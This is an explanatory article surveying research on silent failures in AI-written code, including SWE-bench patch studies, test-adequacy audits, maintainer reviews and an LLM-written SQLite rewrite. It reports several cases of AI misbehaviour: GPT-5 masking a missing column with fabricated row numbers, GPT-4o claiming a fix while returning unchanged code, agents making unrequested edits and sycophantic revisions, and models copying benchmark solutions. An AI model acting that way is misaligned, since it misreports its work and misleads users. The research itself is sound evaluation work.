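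All the trades were in bitcoin, but *BacktestBench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with shares listed in mainland China. It tested 23 models, again using descriptions that models had written from code. Five volunteers checked 200 of the descriptions and judged 97.5% of them complete. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 96% for identifying the indicators in a strategy but calculated the requested result correctly in only 51.7% of cases. Models did worst on statistics with awkward formulas, such as volatility, so part of that gap is unrelated to trading rules. Gemini was right 90.4% of the time when asked which of several shares did best under a strategy. A program can get every figure slightly wrong and still pick the right share, so checks like this make the code look better than it is.

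*Market-Bench* (Srivastava, Jung and Mateega, 2025) gave 13 models three standard strategies for US shares and also compared their results with those of reference programs. On a strategy that trades Coca-Cola against Pepsi, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a working program in all five rounds, with an average error of 193. This scored worse than having no program, since Amazon's Nova Premier never produced a working one and was assigned an error of 133, the score for only repeating the starting figures. Qwen3 Max's programs also ran every time, but their average error of 409 million would be hard for a user to overlook.

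These three benchmarks are precise because each task has one correct answer. Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues (2026) aimed for realism instead in *QuantCode-Bench*. All but 8 of its 400 descriptions come from Reddit, TradingView and similar sites, and it has no reference programs. A program passes if it runs, it makes at least one trade, and a model that reads the code judges that it matches the description. That judge accepted every silent failure Wang, Wang and He gave it. Across all models, 48.2% of first attempts passed. The pass rate rose to 81.8% when models were shown what had gone wrong and allowed up to ten attempts. Failed backtests dropped from 26.8% to 7.9% of tasks, and programs that never traded from 17.8% to 4.7%. But the share that the judge rejected for not matching the description rose from 2.7% to 5.6%, probably because more programs reached the judge.

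## Coding agents that submit the same wrong fix every time

*MintEval* gave each model one attempt per task, so its results don't show whether a second attempt would have failed in the same way. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave coding agents five attempts at each of 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five Python projects. The agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. All four models used the same simple software, which lets a model type commands into a terminal. Every run started from a fresh copy of the project and could last up to 250 steps.

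### Submitting a patch and solving the issue

Mehta recorded how often a run ended with a patch (the submit rate) and how often the patch passed all the tests (the resolve rate).

| Model | Submit rate | Resolve rate | Tasks with five patches, none passing | Share of failed runs on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
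| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, and 56% of its patches failed. Gemini submitted patches least often, but about 71% of them passed, the highest share of the four agents. In all five runs of one task, Gemini repeated the same search commands until it ran out of steps and never edited anything, a failure that is easy to notice because it leaves no patch. Ranking the agents by how often they submitted a patch would put GPT-5 first and Gemini last. By resolve rate, Claude is clearly first, while the order of Gemini and GPT-5 is uncertain because their margins of error overlap.

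Serious leaderboards already rank models by tests passed. Mehta replies that a team using an agent on new bugs rarely has a trustworthy test for each fix, so the team tracks whether runs finish instead.

The last two columns of the table concern what Mehta calls "silent semantic failure", in which a model submits a patch in all five runs at a task and none of the five passes. The rate is the share of a model's failed runs that come from such tasks. GPT-5 passed in 111 of its 250 runs and failed in 139. It had 19 tasks with five failed patches each, so the rate is:

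19 × 5 / 139 = 95 / 139 ≈ 68%

The 95 runs are 38% of all GPT-5's runs. The other 44 failed runs were on tasks that GPT-5 solved at least once, and they also ended with a finished patch that failed the tests. Someone who runs the agent only once would have no more warning of these failures than of the 95. However, Mehta checked only that the patches failed their tests. Some may crash as soon as anyone uses the feature they changed, which a user would notice.

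### A warning or a removal

Mehta's main example, astropy-13236, comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. When a user puts a structured array (one whose rows have several named fields) into an Astropy table, the library converts it to a special type with the line `data = data.view(NdarrayMixin)`. The conversion dates from when ordinary table columns could not handle such arrays properly. The human fix removes the conversion by deleting four lines.

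In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a `FutureWarning`, which warns users that the behaviour will change in a later version. Each run took 30 to 50 steps. GPT-5 made the same choice in about seven steps. Each model submitted five patches, and all ten failed.

Mehta calls this a misinterpretation, but the text of the issue, reproduced in Lightrun's *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin*, makes that doubtful. The issue's author proposed first adding a `FutureWarning` that structured arrays would become ordinary columns in version 5.2, then removing the conversion in 5.2. The models added the warning, but the tests required the removal. The right choice depended on which release the maintainers were preparing, which they discussed in comments below the issue. The request was ambiguous, and the patches would have satisfied a developer who wanted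 the warning.

A careful agent could still have looked for clues in the project. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, including this one, with and without a simulated user who kept editing the code. In one run with the simulated user, GPT 5.5 set out to check the version and existing tests to decide whether the issue called for the warning or the final behaviour. Without the simulated user, Qwen 3.7 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved the task, though memorised fixes may have helped. When the simulated user restored part of the conversion and insisted on keeping it, Qwen decided to add a `FutureWarning` and failed.

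We don't know how many of the other failed patches were defensible. Mehta grants that the tests are imperfect but counts every failed patch as wrong. An unfair test would also produce repeated failures, however good the agent. OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it re-examined from the benchmark. At that rate, about 11 of GPT-5's 19 tasks would be suspect, although a flaw in a task doesn't make GPT-5's patch right. The eight tasks that no model solved in any run are the most suspect.

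### Why agreement between runs proves little

If every GPT-5 run had the same 56% chance of failing, independently of the others, all five runs would fail on fewer than three of the 50 tasks. All five failed on 19, so the failures are concentrated on particular tasks. The agent may be making the same mistake each time on those tasks, or they may be so hard that the agent fails in a different way each time.

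To find out which, Mehta measured how similar the five failed patches for a task were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text of GPT-5's patches overlapped by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. By another measure, 36% of the distinct code words in a pair of patches appeared in both, compared with 5% for different tasks. The results for the other three models were similar. Mehta concludes that the agents repeatedly arrive at the same wrong fix.

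However, this comparison is a weak test, because any two patches for the same bug, right or wrong, are likely to edit the same few lines and so look more alike than patches for unrelated bugs. Mehta also reports an average similarity of 0.29 for GPT-5's patches across all 50 tasks, including those it solved, apparently on the same text measure. GPT-5's failed patches, at 0.27, were therefore about as similar to one another as its patches in general, and much less similar than five identical patches would be. Astropy-13236 remains the clearest evidence of an agent repeating the same reading of a task, because Mehta describes what those patches did.

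This makes agreement between runs less useful to a user who has no tests. A common way to improve a model's answers is to ask several times and take the most frequent one, which works if correct answers match and wrong ones differ. On astropy-13236, the vote would have been unanimous for a patch that failed. Five runs of one model share their training and the request, so if either leads the model to misread the task, further runs repeat the error. In an extreme case of consistent failure from *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark of improvements to qualities of code other than its function, an agent running on GPT-4.1 had an overall score of exactly 0.0 in each of five rounds.

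A second model may not help much either. Based on the overlap Mehta reports, Llama 4 also failed silently on about 17 of the 19 tasks where GPT-5 did. But Llama 4 failed silently on 33 of all 50 tasks, so we would expect an overlap of 12 or 13 by chance. The larger overlap suggests that some tasks mislead both models or have tests that are unfair to both.

Disagreement between patches is more informative. If two patches behave differently, at least one is wrong or the request has more than one reading, and both possibilities are worth checking. GPT-5 had mixed results on at least 11 of the 50 tasks, which contradicts Mehta's statement that on almost every task, either all five runs passed or none did. Its 44 remaining failures were on tasks where at least one run passed, so no task can account for more than four of them. With three attempts instead of one, GPT-5's resolve rate would rise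 from 44% to 58%, but only if a reliable check, such as the hidden tests, picked out the passing patch.

Results also vary a good deal between runs on other benchmarks. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which covers coding work other than resolving issues, agents typically completed a third to a half as many tasks in all three attempts as they did in at least one. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) analysed repeated runs by two older Llama models on 522 issues and attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to the difficulty of the issue and 42% to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. Retrying therefore has a real chance of success on some issues and almost none on others, and the user can't easily tell which are which.

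Mehta suggests looking at the length of a run, because shorter runs tended to fail silently more often. The correlation was weak (r = -0.26) and was calculated across four models. GPT-5 worked fastest and failed silently far more often than Claude or Gemini, so the correlation may reflect differences between models more than differences between runs. Shi and Assunção tested this kind of signal on seven recent models, using programs that read the first part of an agent's run and predict whether it will fail. Given one failed and one successful run, the programs rated the failed run as riskier about 62% of the time. A score based only on how many other models had failed to fix the same issue did so 92% of the time. Once the researchers accounted for the model and the difficulty of the issue, reading the run did not measurably improve the predictions.

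The strongest models in these newer studies fail much less often than GPT-5 did. Undisturbed, Claude Opus 4.8 solved an average of 85.2% of Tan and colleagues' tasks over three rounds, and GPT 5.5 solved 80.5%. These tasks differ from Mehta's, and we can't tell from the averages whether the same tasks failed in every round. Shi and Assunção had only one run per issue from each of seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 994 failures, 45% were on 64 issues that none of the seven solved. How often current models repeat the same wrong fix is still unknown, and Shi and Assunção plan to collect repeated runs to find out.

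### Two prompts that did not help

Mehta tried two instructions that told agents to think about an issue before editing anything, which might help if they misunderstand it. Neither meaningfully raised the resolve rate. The first told the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its plan for the fix. Claude's resolve rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. The second, which Mehta tried only on GPT-5, told it to write and run a small test that failed because of the bug. The resolve rate was 44.0%.

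The second instruction reduced the number of tasks with five failed patches from 19 to 16. Some of that drop may not be progress, because a task also leaves this category if one of its five runs ends without a patch, which happened in six of the 250 runs with this instruction. Results also differed by project, from a gain of 6 percentage points (three of 50 runs) on Django, a web framework, to a loss of 10 points (five of 50 runs) on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library.

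A test an agent writes can only check the code against the agent's own reading of the task. On astropy-13236, an agent that expects a warning would naturally test for one, see the test fail, add the warning and see the test pass.

Showing an agent a failing test from outside should be more useful, since it contradicts the wrong reading. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues tested this in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) with five models and short faulty Python programs that the models had failed to repair at the first attempt. Each model got up to five more attempts and saw a failing test case before each one. Most of the successful repairs came in the first two of these attempts. After that, the models tended to return to the same places in the code and make similar changes. They ran with little or no extended reasoning, but in a smaller trial, more reasoning did not get them past this point.

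### Bugs that someone had already fixed

Mehta also tested whether agents notice that a bug has already been fixed. For ten of the tasks, Mehta applied the human fix before the agent started, but still gave it the original bug report. The right response was to try to reproduce the bug, find it gone and submit nothing. Each model had five runs per task, and submitted code changes in 60% to 90% of them, depending on the model. GPT-5 did best, submitting an empty patch in 40% of its runs.

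Mehta used only ten tasks and counted every non-empty patch as a false action, even though adding a test for a fixed bug can be useful. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version with 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and five newer models. They did not count changes to tests, comments or documentation. The agents still made unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the fix was the latest entry in the project's history and they could look it up.

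The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. These are the shares of runs in which the agent left the working code alone:

| Instruction added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and if it is gone, say so and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

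Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first did not help, and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. A model that labelled the records of Sonnet's runs found that Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs under this instruction. Sonnet left the code alone in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of runs it edited the code despite recognising that the bug was gone. With the last instruction, it recognised the fix about as often (81.0%) but then nearly always left the code alone. The difference seems to be whether the agent has been told that making no change is acceptable. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, since nearly all training tasks require a change.

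Many of these edits did little harm. The labelling model judged that 47.1% of Sonnet's editing runs included changes that did not affect the program's behaviour, and that in 87.1% the agent fixed a similar problem the report had not mentioned. In those runs, the user gets a change they did not ask for, presented as a fix for a bug that no longer exists.

The instruction that worked best, to stop if the bug was gone, also made Sonnet more likely to leave the code alone when the bug was still there. In another test, the researchers took 150 issues and applied a failed fix by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, to each. With no added instruction, Sonnet left the code alone in 70.7% of cases. The failed fix also made it much less likely to solve the issue, which it did in 8.7% of cases, compared with 27.3% without the failed fix. With the instruction to stop if the bug was gone, Sonnet left the code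 alone in 81.3% of cases and solved 6.0%.

A wrong diagnosis, like a stale bug report, can give a model a false premise. In their main experiment, Jaiswal and colleagues gave models 538 faulty programs, each with a plausible explanation that blamed the wrong part of the code. When asked whether the explanation was right, the models mostly answered that it was not. When asked to repair the program using that explanation, the same models usually followed it, and the three open-weight models did worse than with no explanation at all. In the repair task, though, the user has told the model what to change, and a model that ignored such instructions would cause other problems.

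*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same trade-off when users complain about code that works. Depending on the model, agents made an unnecessary edit after 56% to 80% of such complaints, sometimes breaking the code. Ordering one model to stand firm made it ignore more than half of the valid bug reports that arrived mid-task. A better method was to have the agent record what it had established before it read the complaint, so that it could compare the two. This cut the rate of unnecessary edits to between 23% and 50%, and the agent still attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports in one test.

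### A column that does not exist

Sometimes no edit can solve the problem, because the fault is in the data. In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, Twiss (January 2026) tested such a case with a short Python program that loads a table and adds 1 to a column called `index_value`. The table has no such column, so Python stops with an error. Twiss sent the error to several OpenAI models, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. The best a model could do was refuse or return code that would help find the cause.

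GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nearly always did something like this. GPT-4.1, for example, usually printed the names of the existing columns. GPT-5 instead replaced the missing column with the row number in all ten trials. The program then ran and filled the new column with numbers unrelated to the data the user wanted. The numbers looked plausible, like Copilot's made-up checksum for OpenSSL, but nothing in this program would have rejected them. Twiss saw a similar but less consistent tendency in newer Claude models.

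This test used one program with ten trials per model, and two of its features favoured the bad answer. The prompt asked for code only, which ruled out the most natural reply, that the column is missing. Gloaguen and colleagues found that such wording can strongly affect whether a model makes a change. The name `index_value` also suggests the substitution, because the Python library for handling tables calls its row labels the "index". A column called `income` would have been a fairer test. The trials show that GPT-5 could replace a visible failure with a silent one, but they are too few to show that coding assistants in general are getting worse. In *MintEval*, the most capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, had the lowest rate of silent failure.

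## Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

In Mehta's resolve rates, as in every SWE-bench score, a patch counts as right if it passes the tests. But a patch can pass and still be wrong if the tests don't cover the cases where it fails.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django. The function `escape()` makes text safe for a web page by replacing characters such as quotation marks with codes. `urlize()`, which turns web addresses in a text into links, has to decode those codes first. The task django-11276 changes the codes, so both functions need to change. The tests check only the output of `escape()`, so a patch that leaves `urlize()` unchanged passes all of them.

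Tests can also run the faulty line without revealing the fault. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes another Django task, in which the program hands a database password to a second program in a way that only works for text. The developers' fix therefore converts the password to text with `str()`. Twenty-five generated patches left out this conversion but still passed, because the password in the test was "secret", which is already text. If the password were stored as the number 12345, the program would stop with an error.

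The first benchmarks for generated code had the same weakness. HumanEval had an average of 9.6 tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) raised the average to 764 with a system called EvalPlus. EvalPlus prompts ChatGPT for difficult inputs, alters them automatically to make many more, discards any that the problem does not allow, and takes the expected answers from a reference program. The pass rates of 26 models were up to 28.9% lower on the expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, which is the version Dou and colleagues used.

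One faulty program was ChatGPT's function for listing, in sorted order, the elements that two lists share. It sorts the shared elements and then converts them to a set, which in Python has no guaranteed order. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in order, so the function passed the original tests. If both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

### Comparing a patch with the developers' fix

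For a SWE-bench task, the obvious reference program is the project with the developers' fix applied. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compared the developers' fixes with 877 passing patches that three coding agents had submitted for SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's existing tests, and 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the developers' fix passed. One of these patches was supposed to make Django write session data in an older format. It passed the selected tests but failed a test of the function that reads that format.

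To find faults that no existing test covers, they built PatchDiff, which does differential testing: it runs two versions of a program in the same way and looks for differences. It works as follows:

1. PatchDiff records which functions the project's tests call on the way to the changed code, and picks up to ten that lead there most directly.
2. For each function, GPT-4o mini sees both patches and the surrounding code, and writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. It gets ten attempts, and can repair faulty tests twice.
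3. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and discards those that give no stable difference.
4. A person decides whether the difference is an error.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy does not allow points with imaginary coordinates, so it checks the imaginary part of each coordinate with `im(a)`. If the user turns simplification off, `im(1)` stays as it is instead of becoming 0, Python treats it as true, and SymPy rejects the valid point (1, 2). The developers' fix checks whether the imaginary part is known to differ from zero. The generated patch skips the check whenever simplification is off. This fixes the example in the issue, but it also allows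 a point with the coordinate *i*, the square root of -1. PatchDiff found this silent failure by trying to create such a point, which SymPy rejects with the developers' fix but accepts with the generated patch.

Some of the 22 patches would fail with an obvious error. One refers to an undefined error type, so the program crashes if it reaches that line. Half of the 22 did what the issue asked but broke something that had worked before.

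Most of the 51 undecided patches differ from the developers' fix in ways the issue doesn't mention. For example, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file because one part, the canvas, can't be saved. The generated patch leaves the canvas out, and it is still missing when the user loads the figure, whereas with the developers' fix it is available after loading. The issue doesn't specify which behavior the user wanted.

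These undecided cases affect the result greatly. If 22 in 77 of the 260 differing patches are wrong, that makes about 74 wrong patches. Another 23 patches failed the project's wider tests although PatchDiff had found no difference. Together these are 97 of 877 patches, or 11%, which is Wang and colleagues' estimate. It would lower the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. But if all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be 31%. PatchDiff also cannot count differences that GPT-4o mini failed to find.

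### Stronger tests

Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write additional tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Some of the tests target lines that the existing tests never reach. For others, GPT-5 first made subtly wrong versions of the developers' fix that passed the existing tests, then wrote tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The top agent fell to fifth place, with its score dropping from 78.8% to 62.2%. Tests from an earlier system, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, so the measured share of wrong patches depends heavily on who wrote the tests and how.

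Some of the new tests were also wrong. Yu and colleagues found that tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required incidental details of the developers' fix, and they corrected those tests. With those 53 tasks excluded, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches. Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false rejection rate of 10.6%, but Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that this is the share of tasks with an unfair test, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected. A manual review of 100 rejected patches doesn't provide that share either. It attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, but had no category for correct patches.

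New bugs come without hidden tests, so coding agents often write their own tests. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with 449 tasks in which 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tests generated by another system, but 50 of those failed the hidden tests. After rounds of revision against the generated tests, 251 patches passed them, but 64 of those failed the hidden tests. So 22 more patches passed the generated tests, but only 8 more passed the hidden tests as well.

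Making such tests stricter can also make them reject correct patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) had 12 combinations of models and agent software write tests for 619 tasks, then ran those tests on patches that the official tests had already sorted into right and wrong. The combination whose tests caught the most wrong patches (88.57%) accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones.

### Patches that maintainers would not accept

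A project's maintainers, who decide which pull requests to accept, may notice faults that no test covers. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests for SWE-bench Verified issues. The issues came from scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and METR did not tell them which submissions were AI-generated.

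The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them at the time. METR treated this as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divided the AI acceptance rates by it. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated test scores, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

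The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality, for instance long-winded or inconsistent with the project's style. Only the first two reasons can point to a silent failure, because a patch with poor style may work perfectly. The share of silent failures must therefore be smaller than the half that the maintainers rejected, unless they missed many faults. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that functional errors made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections.

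The reasons also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to do what the issue asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. The trade site LeadDev reports one commentator's view that Sonnet 4.5 had largely stopped writing patches that failed at their core function.

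METR recorded one main reason per rejection, so a patch that is both faulty and badly written is counted under only one of those problems. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) was a smaller study of 18 harder tasks, in which its staff scored each patch separately on core function, tests, documentation, formatting and other aspects of quality. That method is better for counting functional faults, but the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

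The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so each reviewer's standards could account for much of the difference.

METR does not regard the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a pull request after review. Better instructions might also prevent many of the quality complaints. The maintainers reviewed the patches without their usual automated checks, and the issues were old enough that they might have recognised the human fixes. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the finding that maintainers would reject half of the passing patches is not an estimate for current agents.

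### 212 changes inspected by hand

Passing the tests is even weaker evidence if nobody has written a test for the change. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and two smaller models to reproduce 212 small changes that people had made to eight open-source C projects. Half of the bug fixes were no longer than four lines. Each model received the file, the name of the function to change and the description that accompanied the human version.

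The researchers ran the project's tests where they could. Then two PhD students independently read every patch, compared it with the human version and traced what it would do with the inputs that had caused the bug. They agreed on every patch. These are GPT-4o's results for four of the projects:

| Project | Changes | Test runs passed | Patches judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg (audio and video) | 75 | 56 of 56 | 10 |
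| wolfSSL (encryption) | 22 | 17 of 17 | 3 |
| jansson (JSON data) | 20 | 15 of 19 | 12 |
| Collections-C (data structures) | 20 | 16 of 18 | 12 |

Only 10 of the FFmpeg patches were right, so at least 46 of the 56 that passed the tests were wrong. Repeating this subtraction for each of the seven projects with tests gives a total of at least 69 wrong patches among the 124 from GPT-4o that passed.

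The rate is so high because many of the original changes came without a new test. If all the existing tests passed before the bug was fixed, they will also pass if the model changes nothing, as happened with GPT-4o on eight of the FFmpeg changes. In one case from Collections-C, it returned the code unchanged and stated that it had fixed the bug. Other patches were incomplete. A bug in the libhl library made a program keep memory it no longer needed, and the fix was to release the memory in two places, but GPT-4o released it in only one. A program with this fault gives the right answers but uses more and more memory.

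SWE-bench's tests always catch a patch that does nothing, so the two sets of results are not comparable. Current agents would also get far more of these changes right than GPT-4o, a 2024 model that had one attempt here and could not run the code. But a test suite that accepts an unchanged program would be no more likely to catch their mistakes than GPT-4o's.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's two audits mainly found the opposite error, tests that reject correct patches. Of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it re-examined, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation detail, such as the function name in the Pylint example. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description never mentioned. In one of these, the developers had fixed three bugs in a SymPy function with a single pull request. The benchmark's description covers one of the bugs, but the tests check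 all three, so a patch that fixes only the described bug will fail.

Including a few with other flaws, 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are faulty, and the 362 that OpenAI did not re-examine may include more.

The second audit covered all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In the first review, coding agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). In the second, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and this review found 249 (34.1%). The published estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

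Some of these tasks are easier for the model to pass because their tests are too weak to detect an incomplete fix. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the problem the engineers chose most often. The figure was 4.1% in the review by agents. The true share may be higher, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and an incomplete fix that passes a weak test leaves no failure to investigate.

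Models can pass some broken tasks. By the time of the audit, the best models passed 80.3% of all the tasks. If 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests were weak or because the models guessed or knew what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Datacurve, which publishes a competing benchmark, reviewed a sample of SWE-Bench Pro's verdicts and judged about a third of them wrong, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

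Other checks have found far fewer correct patches among the failures. METR's maintainers looked at some failing patches for 27 issues and found valid ones for only one issue. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one agent plants a bug in a project and writes a hidden test for it, and another agent has to repair the bug. The researchers read 50 repairs that had failed only the hidden test and judged that 45 had missed the bug, 3 were correct and 2 were unclear. In two of the three correct repairs, the program correctly rejected an invalid login token but reported a different error from the one the test checked for.

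These low rates don't contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, which would be more likely to have unfair tests. As models improve, they solve more of the tasks with fair tests, so unfair tests cause a growing share of the remaining failures. The rate of false rejection, 6% among today's failures, could therefore be much higher for a later model on the same benchmark.

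The developers' own code can be wrong as well. In one change that Chong and colleagues examined, the description specifies a function that returns 0 when given something other than a JSON object. The human version returns -1. All three models wrote code to return 0, as specified. Their patches failed to compile for unrelated reasons, but if they had compiled, the 0 would have counted as an error in a comparison with the human version.

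### How the two errors affect failure rates

Suppose an agent submits 100 patches, of which 60 pass the tests and 40 fail. Taken at face value, 40 are wrong. The true number depends on how many verdicts are mistaken in each direction:

| Passing patches that are wrong | Failing patches that are right | Patches actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (11%) | 2 (6%) | 45 |
| 12 (20%) | 2 (6%) | 50 |
| 7 (11%) | 20 (50%) | 27 |

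The 11% is Wang and colleagues' estimate, the 20% comes from Yu and colleagues' stronger tests, and the 6% comes from *SWE-Duel*. The 50% is an assumption, for an agent so good that half of its failures are due to unfair tests. The two errors can cancel out. If 7 wrong patches pass and 7 right ones fail, the score of 60% is correct, although 14 of the 100 verdicts are mistaken.

When a user relies on tests, a correct patch that fails wastes time because somebody has to look into it or have the agent try again, while a wrong patch that passes goes into the program. In this example, 7 or 12 silent failures out of 60 therefore get past the tests, whatever happens to the other 40, and that number can't be worked out from an overall score.

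Wu and colleagues note that adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number that pass, whether or not the rejected patches are wrong. A lower score is not evidence of hidden faults until somebody has checked the rejected patches. The patches that still pass may also be wrong, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats even a corrected score as an upper bound. The score is an upper bound only if the tests reject no correct patches.

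Checking patches by hand also leaves some doubt. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), models looked for wrong patches among those that had passed the tests, and had to give a counterexample, a case in which the patch misbehaves, for each one they flagged. Two of the researchers then judged 15 of the flagged patches without knowing the models' verdicts. One thought 10 were wrong, and the other thought 12 were.

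## A database rewrite that passed its tests and ran 20,171 times slower

A program can return the right answers but be so slow that it is nearly useless. SQLite is a small database program that phone and computer applications use to keep their data in a single file. In March 2026, a blogger who writes as KatanaQuant analysed a version of it that language models had written in the programming language Rust. The rewrite compiled, passed its own tests, and read and wrote SQLite's file format. But it took 1,815.43 milliseconds to look up 100 rows by primary key, the column that identifies each row, while SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds.

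Dividing the two gives 20,171, but 0.09 is rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 19,100 to 21,400. The analysis does not name the project, but it mentions components called `MemDatabase` and `VdbeEngine`. Both names also appear in FrankenSQLite, an open-source rewrite of SQLite in Rust, so the project is very probably FrankenSQLite.

### The unrecognised primary key

SQLite gives every row a number and stores the rows in a search tree ordered by that number. If a table has a column declared as `id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY`, `id` is another name for the row number. A query with `WHERE id = 700000` can therefore go straight down the tree to that row, much as a person can find a name in a phone book by repeatedly opening the remaining pages in the middle and ruling out half of them.

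The rewrite had such a tree and could search it. But the code that decides how to carry out a query used the tree only if the query called the row number by one of its built-in names, such as `rowid`. It did not recognise `id` as the same thing, so it read the table from the beginning and checked each row. If it stops at the match, it checks half the table on average:

| Rows in the table | Comparisons with the tree | Comparisons without it | Ratio |
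|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 7 | about 50 | 7 |
| 10,000 | about 14 | about 5,000 | 360 |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 | about 500,000 | 25,000 |

The benchmark used 100 rows, not a million, so the last row does not explain the measured slowdown. At 100 rows, the missing check makes a lookup perhaps 7 to 14 times slower. Most of the 20,171-fold slowdown must come from other faults that KatanaQuant lists, which slow every query whatever the size of the table. The rewrite saved the parsed form of each query for reuse, but copied it and compiled it again each time. It allocated new memory for every page of data it read, and reread the descriptions of all the tables after every committed statement. Adding 100 rows one at a time took about 2.5 seconds, partly because the program made the operating system write more to disk after each row than SQLite does.

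None of these faults changes a query's results. Several are cautious choices, since copying data is the easiest way to satisfy Rust's strict rules about which part of a program owns it.

An early March copy of FrankenSQLite's README already disclosed some of the limitations behind the criticism. It states that it describes the "target end-state architecture" and that the runnable code still used an interim engine, which held tables in memory and saved the whole database as a snapshot. The search tree, page cache and log existed and had extensive tests, but ordinary connections did not yet use them by default, so those tests could all pass without measuring the speed of a user's query. The README also has a table comparing FrankenSQLite with SQLite that describes the planned features in the present tense.

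### Whether a slow answer counts as a failure

The argument against calling this a silent failure is that the code returned the right answers. A request to rewrite SQLite in Rust doesn't include a speed requirement, and some programmers who read the analysis thought it unfair to judge the code by an unstated requirement when one more sentence asking for equivalent performance might have prevented the problem.

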